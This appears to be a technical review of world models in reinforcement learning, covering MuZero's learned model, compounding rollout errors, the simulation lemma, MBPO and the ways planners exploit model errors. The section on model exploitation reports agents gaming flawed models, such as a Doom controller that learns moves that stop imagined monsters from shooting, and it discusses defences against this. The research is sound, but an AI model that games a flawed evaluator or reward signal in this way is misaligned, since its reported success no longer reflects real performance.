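Suppose also that the model's error on each of these mechanisms is at most ε_{k,r} on the training data, and that the new task uses only values of u_k that the training data cover in the same regime. Then the error of the whole prediction is at most √(Σ_k ε²_{k,r}), however unusual the overall combination is.

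In Push-T, when the agent isn't touching the block, its next position depends on its current position and its action. The expert has to approach blocks in many different places, so its data may well cover most directions of movement from most positions, even if the expert seldom moves away from the block. That would explain why the models with true states did so well on Avoid-T. When the agent touches the block, however, the result depends jointly on the point of contact, the block's angle and the action, and a new goal can require new combinations of these.

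The benchmark's checks don't rule that out, because they test each factor separately. In Cube-Diagonal, the angles of the gripper and the cube are both familiar, but the angle between them is new, and it determines how the fingers meet the cube. The contact-rich variants may therefore require the models to extrapolate to new kinds of contact as well as recombine what they learned. The condition also assumes that training identifies the right mechanisms, which data from a single expert may not allow.

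### What MuZero's model knows

MuZero collects its own data, so its training data changes as its behaviour does. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that a simplified version of MuZero's loss trains the model to be value equivalent for the policy that gathered the data. The loss does not require the model to be accurate for other policies.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all with deterministic dynamics. They compared the discounted reward that the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the reward that the environment would actually give. Even for MuZero's own behaviour, the predictions were accurate only over short horizons and got worse over longer ones.

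They then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because MuZero's behaviour became more deterministic.

Unlikely sequences include many that no sensible agent would try, so He and colleagues also used saved versions of the same agent, evaluating the policy from one point in training with the model from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that came later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model mispredicts its rewards. The effect was weaker in Breakout,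 where the evaluation covered only five steps.

MuZero can still play well with such a model because its search rarely strays far from familiar behaviour. At each point in the tree, the search follows the action with the highest score:

Q(z, a) + c π(a | z) √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a))

Here Q is the estimated value of action a in latent state z, N is the number of visits, c sets the weight of the second term, and π is the policy prior, the probability that the policy network assigns to the action. An action with a low prior gets only a small bonus from the second term, so the search seldom examines it. The policy network learns to imitate MuZero's behaviour, which is also the behaviour for which the model is most accurate.

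To test the model without guidance from the policy prior, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior. They also estimated values from random rollouts instead of the value network, which Hamrick and colleagues had suspected of making their own unguided search collapse. Unguided search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but much less well than with the true dynamics. With the policy prior, planning improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though only modestly compared with planning in the true environment, and did not improve on it in Breakout.

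In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also confirmed that the prior led the search to action sequences that the model predicted more accurately. The prior hides the model's weakness by steering the search away from it. Separately, search can favour the model's mistakes.

The three environments are small, and He and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to agents trained with extra losses, such as the self-supervised MuZero that did better on Procgen.

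In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in a very different agent. They trained a language model to act in ScienceWorld, a text environment with elementary science tasks, and used a world model to predict the results of actions the agent considered. When they kept the world model fixed while the policy learned, the share of its predictions that were exactly correct fell from 81 to 68 per cent. When they kept training the world model on the agent's new experience, the share stayed between 84 and 86 per cent. The agent's final success rate was 38.7 per cent with the fixed model and 47.2 per cent with the updated one, though the first figure comes from a single run.

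### Learning from more than one agent

The model can't be updated when the data are fixed. The alternative is to train it on more varied behaviour from the start. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models trained to predict a text environment's response to each action. Most of the training data came from a single agent, GPT-4o.

Their main measure is a consistency ratio. An agent works on a task inside the world model, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means the agent succeeds as often with actions chosen inside the model as with actions chosen in the real environment.

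In ScienceWorld, one of these models predicted 98.6 per cent of replies exactly on data like its training data. Its consistency ratio was 0.90 for GPT-4o but only 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent. Li and colleagues explain that weaker agents take more actions that don't serve the task, which leads them into situations missing from the training data. The ratio can also be low for other reasons. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it was only 0.56 even for GPT-4o, because the model could not reproduce the shop's varied search results.

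For a direct comparison in ScienceWorld, Li and colleagues trained one model on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories and another on 1,000 each from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They tested both with four agents that had contributed no data:

| Agent | Real success | Ratio, GPT-4o data | Ratio, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 1.06 | 1.16 |
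| GPT-4.1 | 43.4% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Average | 37.2% | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Mixed data helped the weakest agent most, as the explanation predicts, but Gemini's ratio fell. The average ratio also overstates the benefit, because GPT-4o-mini succeeds so seldom that a gain of 4 percentage points in its replays greatly increases its ratio. Averaged over the four agents, the success rate of the replays rose only from 33.3 to 33.7 per cent.

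The mixed data made more difference to the agents' success rate inside the model. The four agents succeeded 25.9 per cent of the time in the GPT-4o model and 43.5 per cent in the mixed one, compared with 37.2 per cent in reality. The GPT-4o model misestimated individual agents' success rates by an average of 11 percentage points, and the mixed model by 6. Mixed data therefore made the model better at predicting how well an unfamiliar agent would do, but hardly improved the actions the agents chose inside it.

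### Reweighting the data or collecting more

With a fixed dataset, a designer can also give rare actions more weight. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a loss that weights each example by ν(a | x) / π_b(a | x), where π_b is the policy that collected the data, x is the scene and ν is a uniform distribution over the actions of interest. On the grid, where those actions are east and north, each step east from the start gets a weight of about 0.5 and each step north a weight of 25. Ignoring the action now adds at least 1 bit per step to the training loss, instead of 0.14. A second stage of training can replace ν with the planner's own distribution of actions, which makes the model most accurate where the planner uses it.

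Reweighting can't supply outcomes that nobody recorded. If the expert never went north, there is no example to weight, and if it went north twice, the model still has only two examples. Sampling more rollouts for each candidate action doesn't help either, since it reduces random variation in the estimates but not the model's bias. The remaining option is to try the missing actions. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* proposes choosing them by rewarding the robot for collecting data that shows how its actions affect what happens next.

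## How do small prediction errors grow over a long rollout?

A model can predict each step almost correctly and still be badly wrong after fifty steps, because each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one. How fast the error grows depends on the model's accuracy and on whether the environment shrinks or magnifies small differences between states.

### From one step to fifty

Suppose that, from any state, the model's prediction is at most a distance ε from the true next state. After n steps of a rollout, the predicted state is a distance e_n from the state the environment would really have reached. The next step adds a new error of up to ε, and it also stretches or shrinks the existing error. If one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most K, the Lipschitz constant, then

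e_{n+1} ≤ K e_n + ε

The rollout starts from the true state, so e_0 = 0. Substituting repeatedly gives

e_n ≤ ε (1 + K + K² + … + K^{n−1}) = ε (K^n − 1) / (K − 1)

or simply nε when K = 1. With ε = 0.01, the bound is:

| K | Typical motion | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Stable: a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Neutral: a robot moving by fixed amounts across an open floor | 0.10 | 0.50 |
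| 1.1 | Unstable or chaotic: a pole tipping over | 0.16 | 11.6 |

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this bound for random environments too. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. K can be the Lipschitz constant of the model or of the real environment, whichever is smaller. The bound is exact for some linear systems, where each new error has the same direction as the last.

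Contact can make K very large for a moment. If a real ball just clears the edge of a table, an error of a millimetre can make the modelled ball clip the edge and go in a different direction. The effect is milder on the four-by-four grid. If one robot is in the cell north of the start, another is one cell farther north, and both move east, the first runs into the wall and the second moves, so the distance between them doubles from one cell to two. K is therefore 2, and with ε = 0.01 the bound after ten steps is about 10 cells, although no two cells are more than six apart. The bound assumes that the error doubles at every step, but it can double only beside the wall.

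Asadi and colleagues also tested whether limiting K helps an agent. They trained models of Cart Pole and Pendulum, capping the network's weights at different levels to limit K. They then trained policies inside the models and ran those policies in the real environments. An intermediate cap gave the best policies. Errors can grow quickly with a loose cap, while a very tight cap probably makes the model too smooth to describe the motion.

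### From prediction error to value error

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, converts one-step error into error in a policy's value. Let V be the policy's true value function and V̂ its value function in the model. Suppose that the model has the correct reward function, that rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and that the model's next-state distribution P̂ differs from the true distribution P by at most ε in total variation. This means that the model misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability at each step. By the Bellman equation,

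V̂(s) − V(s) = γ (E_P̂[V̂(s′)] − E_P[V̂(s′)]) + γ E_P[V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

The first term is the effect of the model's error at this step. All values lie between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), so misplacing a fraction ε of the probability changes the expected value by at most ε r_max/(1 − γ). The second term is the value error at the next state. If D is the largest value error in any state, then

D ≤ γ ε r_max/(1 − γ) + γ D

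and therefore

D ≤ γ ε r_max/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99 r_max. No value can exceed 100 r_max, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, even for a model that is 99 per cent right at every step.

Part of the problem is the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the model misplace a fresh 1 per cent of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much of the two distributions still agrees, which is at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps. With the correct reward function, this gives

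D ≤ r_max [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ]

or about 49.7 r_max in the example. Lobel and Parr also show that no smaller bound can hold in general. Imagine a machine that earns r_max at every step forever, and a model in which it has a 1 per cent chance per step of breaking down for good. The model is nearly right about each step but gives the machine only about half its true value. If an agent chooses the policy that looks best in the model, the guarantee on its loss is twice as large, which again leaves almost nothing.

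Real agents usually do better because few environments penalize errors this heavily. A typical misprediction leaves the agent in a slightly wrong state where it can still earn most of the reward. The errors also don't have to be small everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model, so mistakes about those it avoids don't add to the average.

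Total variation is also a crude measure for continuous states. A model that puts a cart one millimetre from its true position has a total variation of 1, the worst possible, if both the model and the environment are deterministic. A value bound by Asadi and colleagues uses distance instead:

D ≤ γ K_R ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

ε is again a distance, and K_R is how quickly the reward changes with distance. The factor 1/(1 − γK) replaces 1/(1 − γ), which lowers it from 100 to about 9 when γ is 0.99 and K is 0.9. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a similar bound for environments in which nearby states move closer together.

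### Training a model on its own mistakes

A model is usually trained to predict one step ahead, with only real states as inputs. In a rollout, it receives its own predictions as inputs, and these may be unlike anything in the training data.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows how small errors grow in Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each target has a bullseye that slides back and forth. The model receives only the current image, so it can't tell which way a centred bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly. The model with the lowest possible one-step error was still almost useless for planning. After drawing a bullseye wrongly, it had to predict the next image from one that the game would never produce, and it made more mistakes. Within a few steps, the targets themselves tended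 to disappear. Another model with the same limitation made the same errors on real images but recovered from them, so one-step error doesn't distinguish the useful model from the useless one.

Talvitie's remedy, hallucinated replay, runs the model and the environment side by side with the same actions. It trains the model to predict the environment's next state from the model's own current state, even if that state is wrong. In Shooter with moving bullseyes, this produced a good policy where ordinary training failed. Ordinary training worked better when the bullseyes stood still, which made a perfect model possible.

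The method can also train the model to make wrong predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads in the environment and tails in the model's rollout. The model should predict that its coin will stay on tails, but it is trained to predict heads. Talvitie notes that any method that compares sampled rollouts with real ones has this problem in random environments. In deterministic environments, the method can create a feedback loop. If a target has vanished from the model's image but not from the game, the model learns that targets can appear out of nowhere, which makes its later training images even less realistic. With one model for all steps, performance in Shooter collapsed as the training rollouts got longer. Using a separate model for each step avoided the loop.

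A multi-step loss starts from a real state, rolls the model out for H steps and penalizes the error at each one:

L = Σ_h w_h ‖ẑ_{t+h} − z_{t+h}‖²

Here ẑ is the predicted state, z is the real state or its encoding, and w_h is the weight given to step h. MuZero applies the same principle in its five-step training, with rewards, values and policies as the targets. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) argues that a low one-step loss controls a planner's errors only indirectly, and trains a latent model on the multi-step predictions that the planner will use. The weights matter because late steps show how errors compound but are also harder to predict. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) bases its weights on an error bound like the one above.

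A simpler method is to add random noise to the model's input during training and leave the target unchanged. The model then learns to make sensible predictions from a slightly corrupted state or video frame. This needs no rollouts, but random noise only roughly resembles the model's real mistakes, which tend to be systematic. Too much noise could also hide details that affect what happens next.

Another option is to predict several steps ahead at once, which avoids most of the feedback. The model in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) takes a state and a sequence of h actions and predicts the state after the last action. With h = 10, a 50-step rollout requires feeding a prediction back into the model only four times. But each prediction is harder to learn, because with four possible actions there are about a million ten-step sequences, and the data will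 contain few of them for any given state.

### Short rollouts from real states

An agent can also limit compounding by stopping each rollout early. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, developed this idea in an agent called model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which repeats the following steps:

1. Act in the real environment and store the experience in a replay buffer.
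2. Train an ensemble of models on the buffer. Each one predicts a distribution over the next state and reward.
3. Pick stored states at random and, from each, roll the current policy out in the model for k steps. A randomly chosen member of the ensemble makes each prediction.
4. Train the policy on the predicted transitions with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm.

These are called branched rollouts because each one starts from a state the agent visited. A task can last 1,000 steps while the model never has to predict more than a few in a row. Dreamer also starts its rollouts from visited states.

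Short rollouts have a cost too. They start where older policies went, which may not be where the current policy would go. Let ε_π be the total variation between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and ε_m the model's one-step error under the current policy. Janner and colleagues prove that the true return falls short of the return from branched rollouts by at most

2 r_max [ γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k ε_m/(1 − γ) ]

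after combining two of their terms. Longer rollouts shrink the first part, since they follow the current policy for longer, but increase the second. One more step lowers the bound as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m. If γ is 0.99 and ε_π is 0.1, the best length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05 and 11 steps for an error of 0.09. For an error of 0.1 or more, it is best not to use the model at all.

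The formula is more useful for understanding this trade-off than for guaranteeing performance. With 69 steps and a model error of 0.05, it allows a shortfall of about 1,690 r_max, even though no return can exceed 100 r_max. An earlier version also assumed that the model's error could grow by twice the change in the policy, which made the best rollout length always zero.

Janner and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy, then tested its predictions for later policies without retraining it. The error grew as the policies diverged, and Jinke He and colleagues found a similar pattern in MuZero. In Janner and colleagues' test, the error grew more slowly when the model had more training data.

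On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training. Keeping k at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse policies than short ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for the agent to learn well. On the four-legged Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC, which uses no model, learned only slightly faster on Hopper when given as many updates per real step as MBPO.

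One-step rollouts probably worked on Hopper because its buffer already contained most of the kinds of state that the policy needed, so trying new actions from those states was enough. In the small maze experiment by Young and colleagues, the data was missing some cells, and the agent could learn about them only from ten-step rollouts. Short rollouts also rely on a value estimate for everything after the last predicted step, which can also be wrong.

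A single rollout length is a compromise if the model is accurate in some places and inaccurate in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts to match.

### How errors grow in practice

*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) measures error growth in an artificial linear system with adjustable stability. The system's three state variables share a pole ρ, an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. Small differences eventually die out if |ρ| is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1.

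When the system was clearly stable, the error rose briefly and then levelled off. The error got much worse as ρ approached 1. When ρ was greater than 1, the predictions diverged so fast that the researchers could not compute the error. Random noise in the system raised the error without making it compound faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had the same effect, provided the strength of the dynamics stayed about the same.

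Lambert and colleagues then compared types of neural network on Cartpole, a quadrotor drone and a robot arm. The type made some difference, but none was best on every system, and they conclude that the system's dynamics often matter considerably more than the model. On data from a real quadrotor, predictions were more accurate when the data came at a lower control frequency, since this is a modest version of predicting in segments, where each step covers more time and fewer steps are needed.

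Prediction error can level off at a high value. In most of these tests, the predictions were already useless for control by then. A model that always predicts zero can't compound its errors, and it did quite well on this measure in the simple linear system.

The same bound applies to latent models, with distances measured between latent states, as *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows. But errors in two different latent spaces are not in the same units, and a collapsed encoder would have no error at all. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which trains a latent model to control quadrotors, deals with this by using a ratio:

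compounding ratio = error of the rollout at step h / error at step h when the model receives the real preceding states

A ratio above 1 means that feeding predictions back into the model added error. Over long horizons, the latent model had a lower ratio than a model that predicted the physical state directly, and it added less new error at each step. The ratio measures only the error added by feeding predictions back, so a model with poor one-step predictions can also have a low ratio.

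Models' errors can follow very different patterns over a rollout, whether or not the models are latent. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models on three simulated tasks. One of them, MoSim, was fairly accurate at first, but its error grew exponentially. The error of the other three changed less with the horizon. *SmallWorlds* suggests that they gradually lost information about the particular situation and relied instead on the general dynamics they had learned. In a task with a spinning object, the error eventually fell, probably because the object came to rest. This is what the bound would suggest for a system that settles into one state, since even a poor rollout can reach the correct final state.

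Video models have similar trouble when they generate each frame from earlier predicted frames. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes two related failures. The first is exposure bias, the mismatch between training on real frames and generating from predicted ones, and the second is a gradual drift of the scene. The remedies the paper lists include methods that periodically return to observed evidence instead of relying on one long rollout.

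### When compounding does little harm

An agent can get this correction from the environment by replanning often. In MPC, each new plan starts from a real observation, which removes the error that built up in the old one. In the unstable system with K = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent that executes 50 steps before observing again may end up to 11.6 away from its prediction. The bound falls to 0.98 if it executes 25 steps, as the planners in the Push-T tests did, to 0.06 for five steps, and to 0.01 for one.

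Replanning doesn't shorten the rollouts that the planner uses to compare actions. According to Lambert and colleagues, these rollouts are 20 to 30 steps long in most work. But the planner only has to rank the candidates correctly. If the model underestimates friction and so overestimates by 10 centimetres how far each candidate will move the robot along a corridor, the best candidate may still rank first.

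Replanning helps only if the robot can recover from a bad first action. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright at the edge of a table, replanning after the cup falls is too late. Errors that differ between candidate plans can also change how the plans rank, and a search tends to select plans whose results the model overestimates.

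## Why do planners and policies exploit errors in the model?

A planner picks the action sequence with the highest predicted return. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its return, so the chosen plan is more likely than an ordinary one to be overestimated. Researchers call this model exploitation. It also affects policies trained in imagination, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most predicted reward.

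### The best-looking of a thousand plans

Suppose every plan has a true value of zero, and the model's estimate of each one contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out over all the plans, but the planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 1.5 when the planner compares 10 plans, 2.5 when it compares 100, and 3.2 when it compares 1,000. Since the true value is zero, the planner overestimates the value of its choice by the same amounts on average.

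Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that this can affect any decision based on imperfect estimates. Their 2007 correction to the paper changes some of the figures but confirms that the overrating shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which in the simplest case multiplies each estimate by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true values, which average zero, and σ² is the variance of the errors. If every plan is worth zero, then τ is 0 and so is every corrected estimate. When σ is the same for all plans, the correction makes the estimates more modest but leaves their order unchanged. It can change the planner's choice only if the model is less certain about some plans than about others.

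In the example, the chosen plan turns out worse than predicted, but the planner loses nothing because all the plans are equally good. Exploitation does harm when the plans the model misjudges most are also worse. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 2, and the model estimates its value correctly. The unfamiliar plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates of them have standard normal errors.

| Unfamiliar plans compared | Chance that one of them looks best | Average real value of the choice |
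|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2 |
| 10 | 21% | 1.59 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

As the search widens, the predicted value of the chosen plan rises from 2 to about 3.2, while its real value falls to almost zero. This may partly explain why MuZero scored worse in new Minipacman mazes when it searched longer with its learned model, although errors in its value estimates could have had the same effect.

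Compounding error affects the rollout of any action sequence, even one fixed in advance. Exploitation can happen even when the model predicts only one step, but it requires a choice between options, so a test on randomly chosen plans can miss it. In the first example, such a test would find an average error of zero, although the model overrates the agent's chosen plan by 3.2. Compounding error also makes exploitation worse, because errors that grow along a rollout give the planner larger overestimates to choose from.

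### Monsters that never shoot

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) saw an agent exploit its world model in Take Cover, a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters at one end of a room shoot fireballs at the agent, which has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model.

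In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some imagined episodes. In others, it moved so that fireballs vanished as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the recurrent network's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access probably made the model's flaws easier to find.

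Their defence was to make the model more random. It predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state and draws a sample from it, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the samples vary. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one on 100 episodes of the real game:

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
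| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier agent on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. The controller survived almost to the time limit in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. Because the model was wrong about every policy, the controller didn't have to find a flaw, so this is not quite exploitation.

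At 1.15, imagined fireballs appeared and moved less predictably. Tricks that depended on one precise chain of predictions often failed, so dodging became the more reliable way to survive. The imagined game was now harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game. At 1.30, the controller learned less well because the imagined game was too hard, though its scores in the real game varied much less.

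Raising the temperature helps only if noise can disrupt the flaws. Finding the right temperature also requires tests in the real game. Since 1,092 is the best of five real scores, it is probably a slight overestimate, for the same reason that a planner overrates its best plan.

### Several models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately, usually from different random starting weights and often on different samples of the data. If each model makes different mistakes, then when a plan exploits one model's mistakes, the other models should predict a low return for it. PETS, an agent that Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, plans with the cross-entropy method and scores each action sequence by its average return over rollouts from several models. ME-TRPO, which Thanard Kurutach and colleagues introduced in the same year, trains a policy on simulated rollouts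 and draws each prediction from a randomly chosen model. When the policy no longer improves in enough of the models, ME-TRPO stops training it and collects more real data.

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the errors are. If K models each have errors with a variance of 1, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With five models whose errors are independent, the best of 1,000 plans would be overrated by about 1.4 instead of 3.2. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it would still be overrated by 2.5, and adding more models could not bring that below 2.3.

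The models in an ensemble can also agree and all be wrong. They usually have the same data, architecture and inputs, so they tend to share any mistake that comes from these, and disagreement reveals only the part of the error that they don't share. For example, models that have all learned to ignore the action will agree about a step that the expert never took, and models that never receive a cart's mass will all predict the same wrong average.

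### Penalties and pessimism

An agent can use signs of uncertainty to lower its estimates. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't discover its mistakes by trying them. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the policy on a penalized reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the reward predicted by the model, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a plan with a predicted return of 12 and a total uncertainty of 3 scores 9, while a plan with a predicted return of 10 and a total uncertainty of 0.5 scores 9.5, so the second plan ranks higher. MOPO measures the spread of each ensemble member's predicted distribution and uses the largest as u.

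The simulation lemma explains why this works. If the reward predictions are correct, a step on which the model misplaces a fraction ε(s, a) of the probability can inflate the predicted return by at most γ ε(s, a) r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward. If the penalty λu(s, a) is at least this large for every state and action, a policy's true return is at least as high as its penalized return in the model.

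This guarantee depends on the accuracy of u. If all the models in an ensemble share a mistake, u may be close to zero where the penalty should be large. The penalty that the theory requires can also be impractically large. With γ = 0.99, λ would be 99 r_max if u equals ε, so a 1 per cent error would cancel almost all of the largest possible reward. In practice, researchers tune λ.

MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues (2020), replaces the gradual penalty with a boundary. If the models' predictions for a state and action differ by more than a threshold, the imagined episode ends with a large negative reward. The resulting policy avoids anything unfamiliar, including actions that would have worked. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* lists this need for pessimism among the limitations of offline reinforcement learning. Pessimism is a particular problem for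 generalization because new tasks often require combinations of states and actions that are rare in the data.

### Where the agent searches and what it learns next

A planner can also avoid unfamiliar plans without measuring uncertainty. It can draw its candidates from a policy that imitates the data, or lower the scores of plans that such a policy would be unlikely to choose. MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect. This defence depends on the data already containing something close to a good plan. On the four-by-four grid, a robot whose data only show it going east would keep going east, even if somebody blocked that route and left the northern one open.

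Short horizons and frequent replanning can limit exploitation as well as compounding error, but they depend on good value estimates and on mistakes being recoverable. Replanning helps only if the new observation changes the prediction. Otherwise, the planner may repeat its mistake. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a closed door, the robot can push against the door, make a new plan and push again.

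The remaining defence is to carry out the planner's choices, record what happens and retrain the model on the results, which include data about plans it overrated. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended such a loop for harder tasks, where random play doesn't reach the relevant situations. The method assumes that the agent can withstand the consequences of bad plans, and that later searches won't find new errors as fast as training removes the old ones.

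### Planning by gradient descent

The planners discussed so far mostly sample action sequences and compare them. Because a neural world model is differentiable, a planner can instead calculate how a small change to each action would alter the predicted outcome, then adjust all the actions to improve that outcome. This method, called gradient-based planning, needs far fewer rollouts, but Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that it also readily exploits the model's errors.

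They used DINO-WM and measured the gap between the real and predicted results of a plan:

Δ = ‖z_real − z_goal‖² − ‖z_predicted − z_goal‖²

Here z_goal is the encoding of the goal, z_predicted is the model's final latent state, and z_real is the encoding of the state the simulator reached. A large positive Δ means the plan ended farther from the goal than the model predicted. In PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a maze, gradient-based planning steadily reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the real one. The cross-entropy method showed almost no gap, even though it compared 9,000 candidates for each plan.

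The model's errors on those candidates were probably far from independent, because similar plans tend to have similar errors. The cross-entropy method also averages its best candidates, which favours broad regions of good plans over a single plan with an unusually high score. Gradient descent, by contrast, can follow the model's errors to one precise action sequence, much as a small, carefully chosen change to an image can fool a classifier.

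All the planners used a horizon of five actions and replanned after executing the first one, so short horizons and frequent replanning did not prevent the problem. Agrawal and colleagues then tried two ways of fine-tuning the model. The first retrained it on the true outcomes of the gradient planner's own action sequences, which requires a simulator. The second, adversarial training, uses only the original data. For each recorded transition, it finds the small changes to the latent state and the action that most increase the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome anyway:

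min_θ E [ max_{δ_z, δ_a} ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, δ_z and δ_a are the changes within fixed limits, and z′ is the encoding of the actual next observation. This makes the predictions smoother, so the planner finds fewer narrow errors to exploit. The success rates were:

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After retraining on the planner's states | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
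|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

After adversarial training, gradient-based planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The two methods performed about equally on two other tasks, in which a robot arm arranges a rope or a pile of small particles.

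Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computation alone won't make gradient-based planning work, but their experiment is too small to establish this. They retrained on 6,000 of the planner's trajectories in Push-T and 500 in PointMaze, while adversarial training used 20,000 and 2,000 recorded trajectories. In Wall, the numbers were equal, but adversarial training made two passes through the data instead of one.

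Adversarial training assumes that small changes to a state or action shouldn't matter, but they do at the edge of a table or the moment of contact. In the Wall task, success fell sharply in some tests when the permitted changes to the latent state were too large.

### Robot policies trained inside video models

Recent work trains vision-language-action models (VLAs) in imagination because improving them by trial and error on physical robots alone is too slow and costly. The policy proposes a sequence of actions, a video model predicts the resulting images, and a learned reward or value predictor scores them. If either the images or the scores are wrong, the policy can learn bad behavior.

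Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, kept the imagined episodes very short. Each one starts from a recorded real situation and lasts for at most two sequences of actions. The agent doesn't have to predict the end of the task, because a value model V estimates progress from each image. The score for a sequence of H actions is

A = (1/H) Σ_k V(ô_{t+k}) − V(o_t)

where o_t is the starting image and ô_{t+k} is the predicted image k steps later. The policy trains on a mixture of imagined and recorded experience. The success rates on a real two-armed robot were:

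| Task | π0.5, trained on demonstrations | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bricks on a moving conveyor | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Packing a backpack | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Closing a box | 35% | 60% | 95% |

RECAP learns from the same recorded data but doesn't use rollouts from a world model. RISE begins with a similar training stage, so most of its lead over RECAP probably comes from its imagined rollouts. All the rates are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests about 20 attempts per task.

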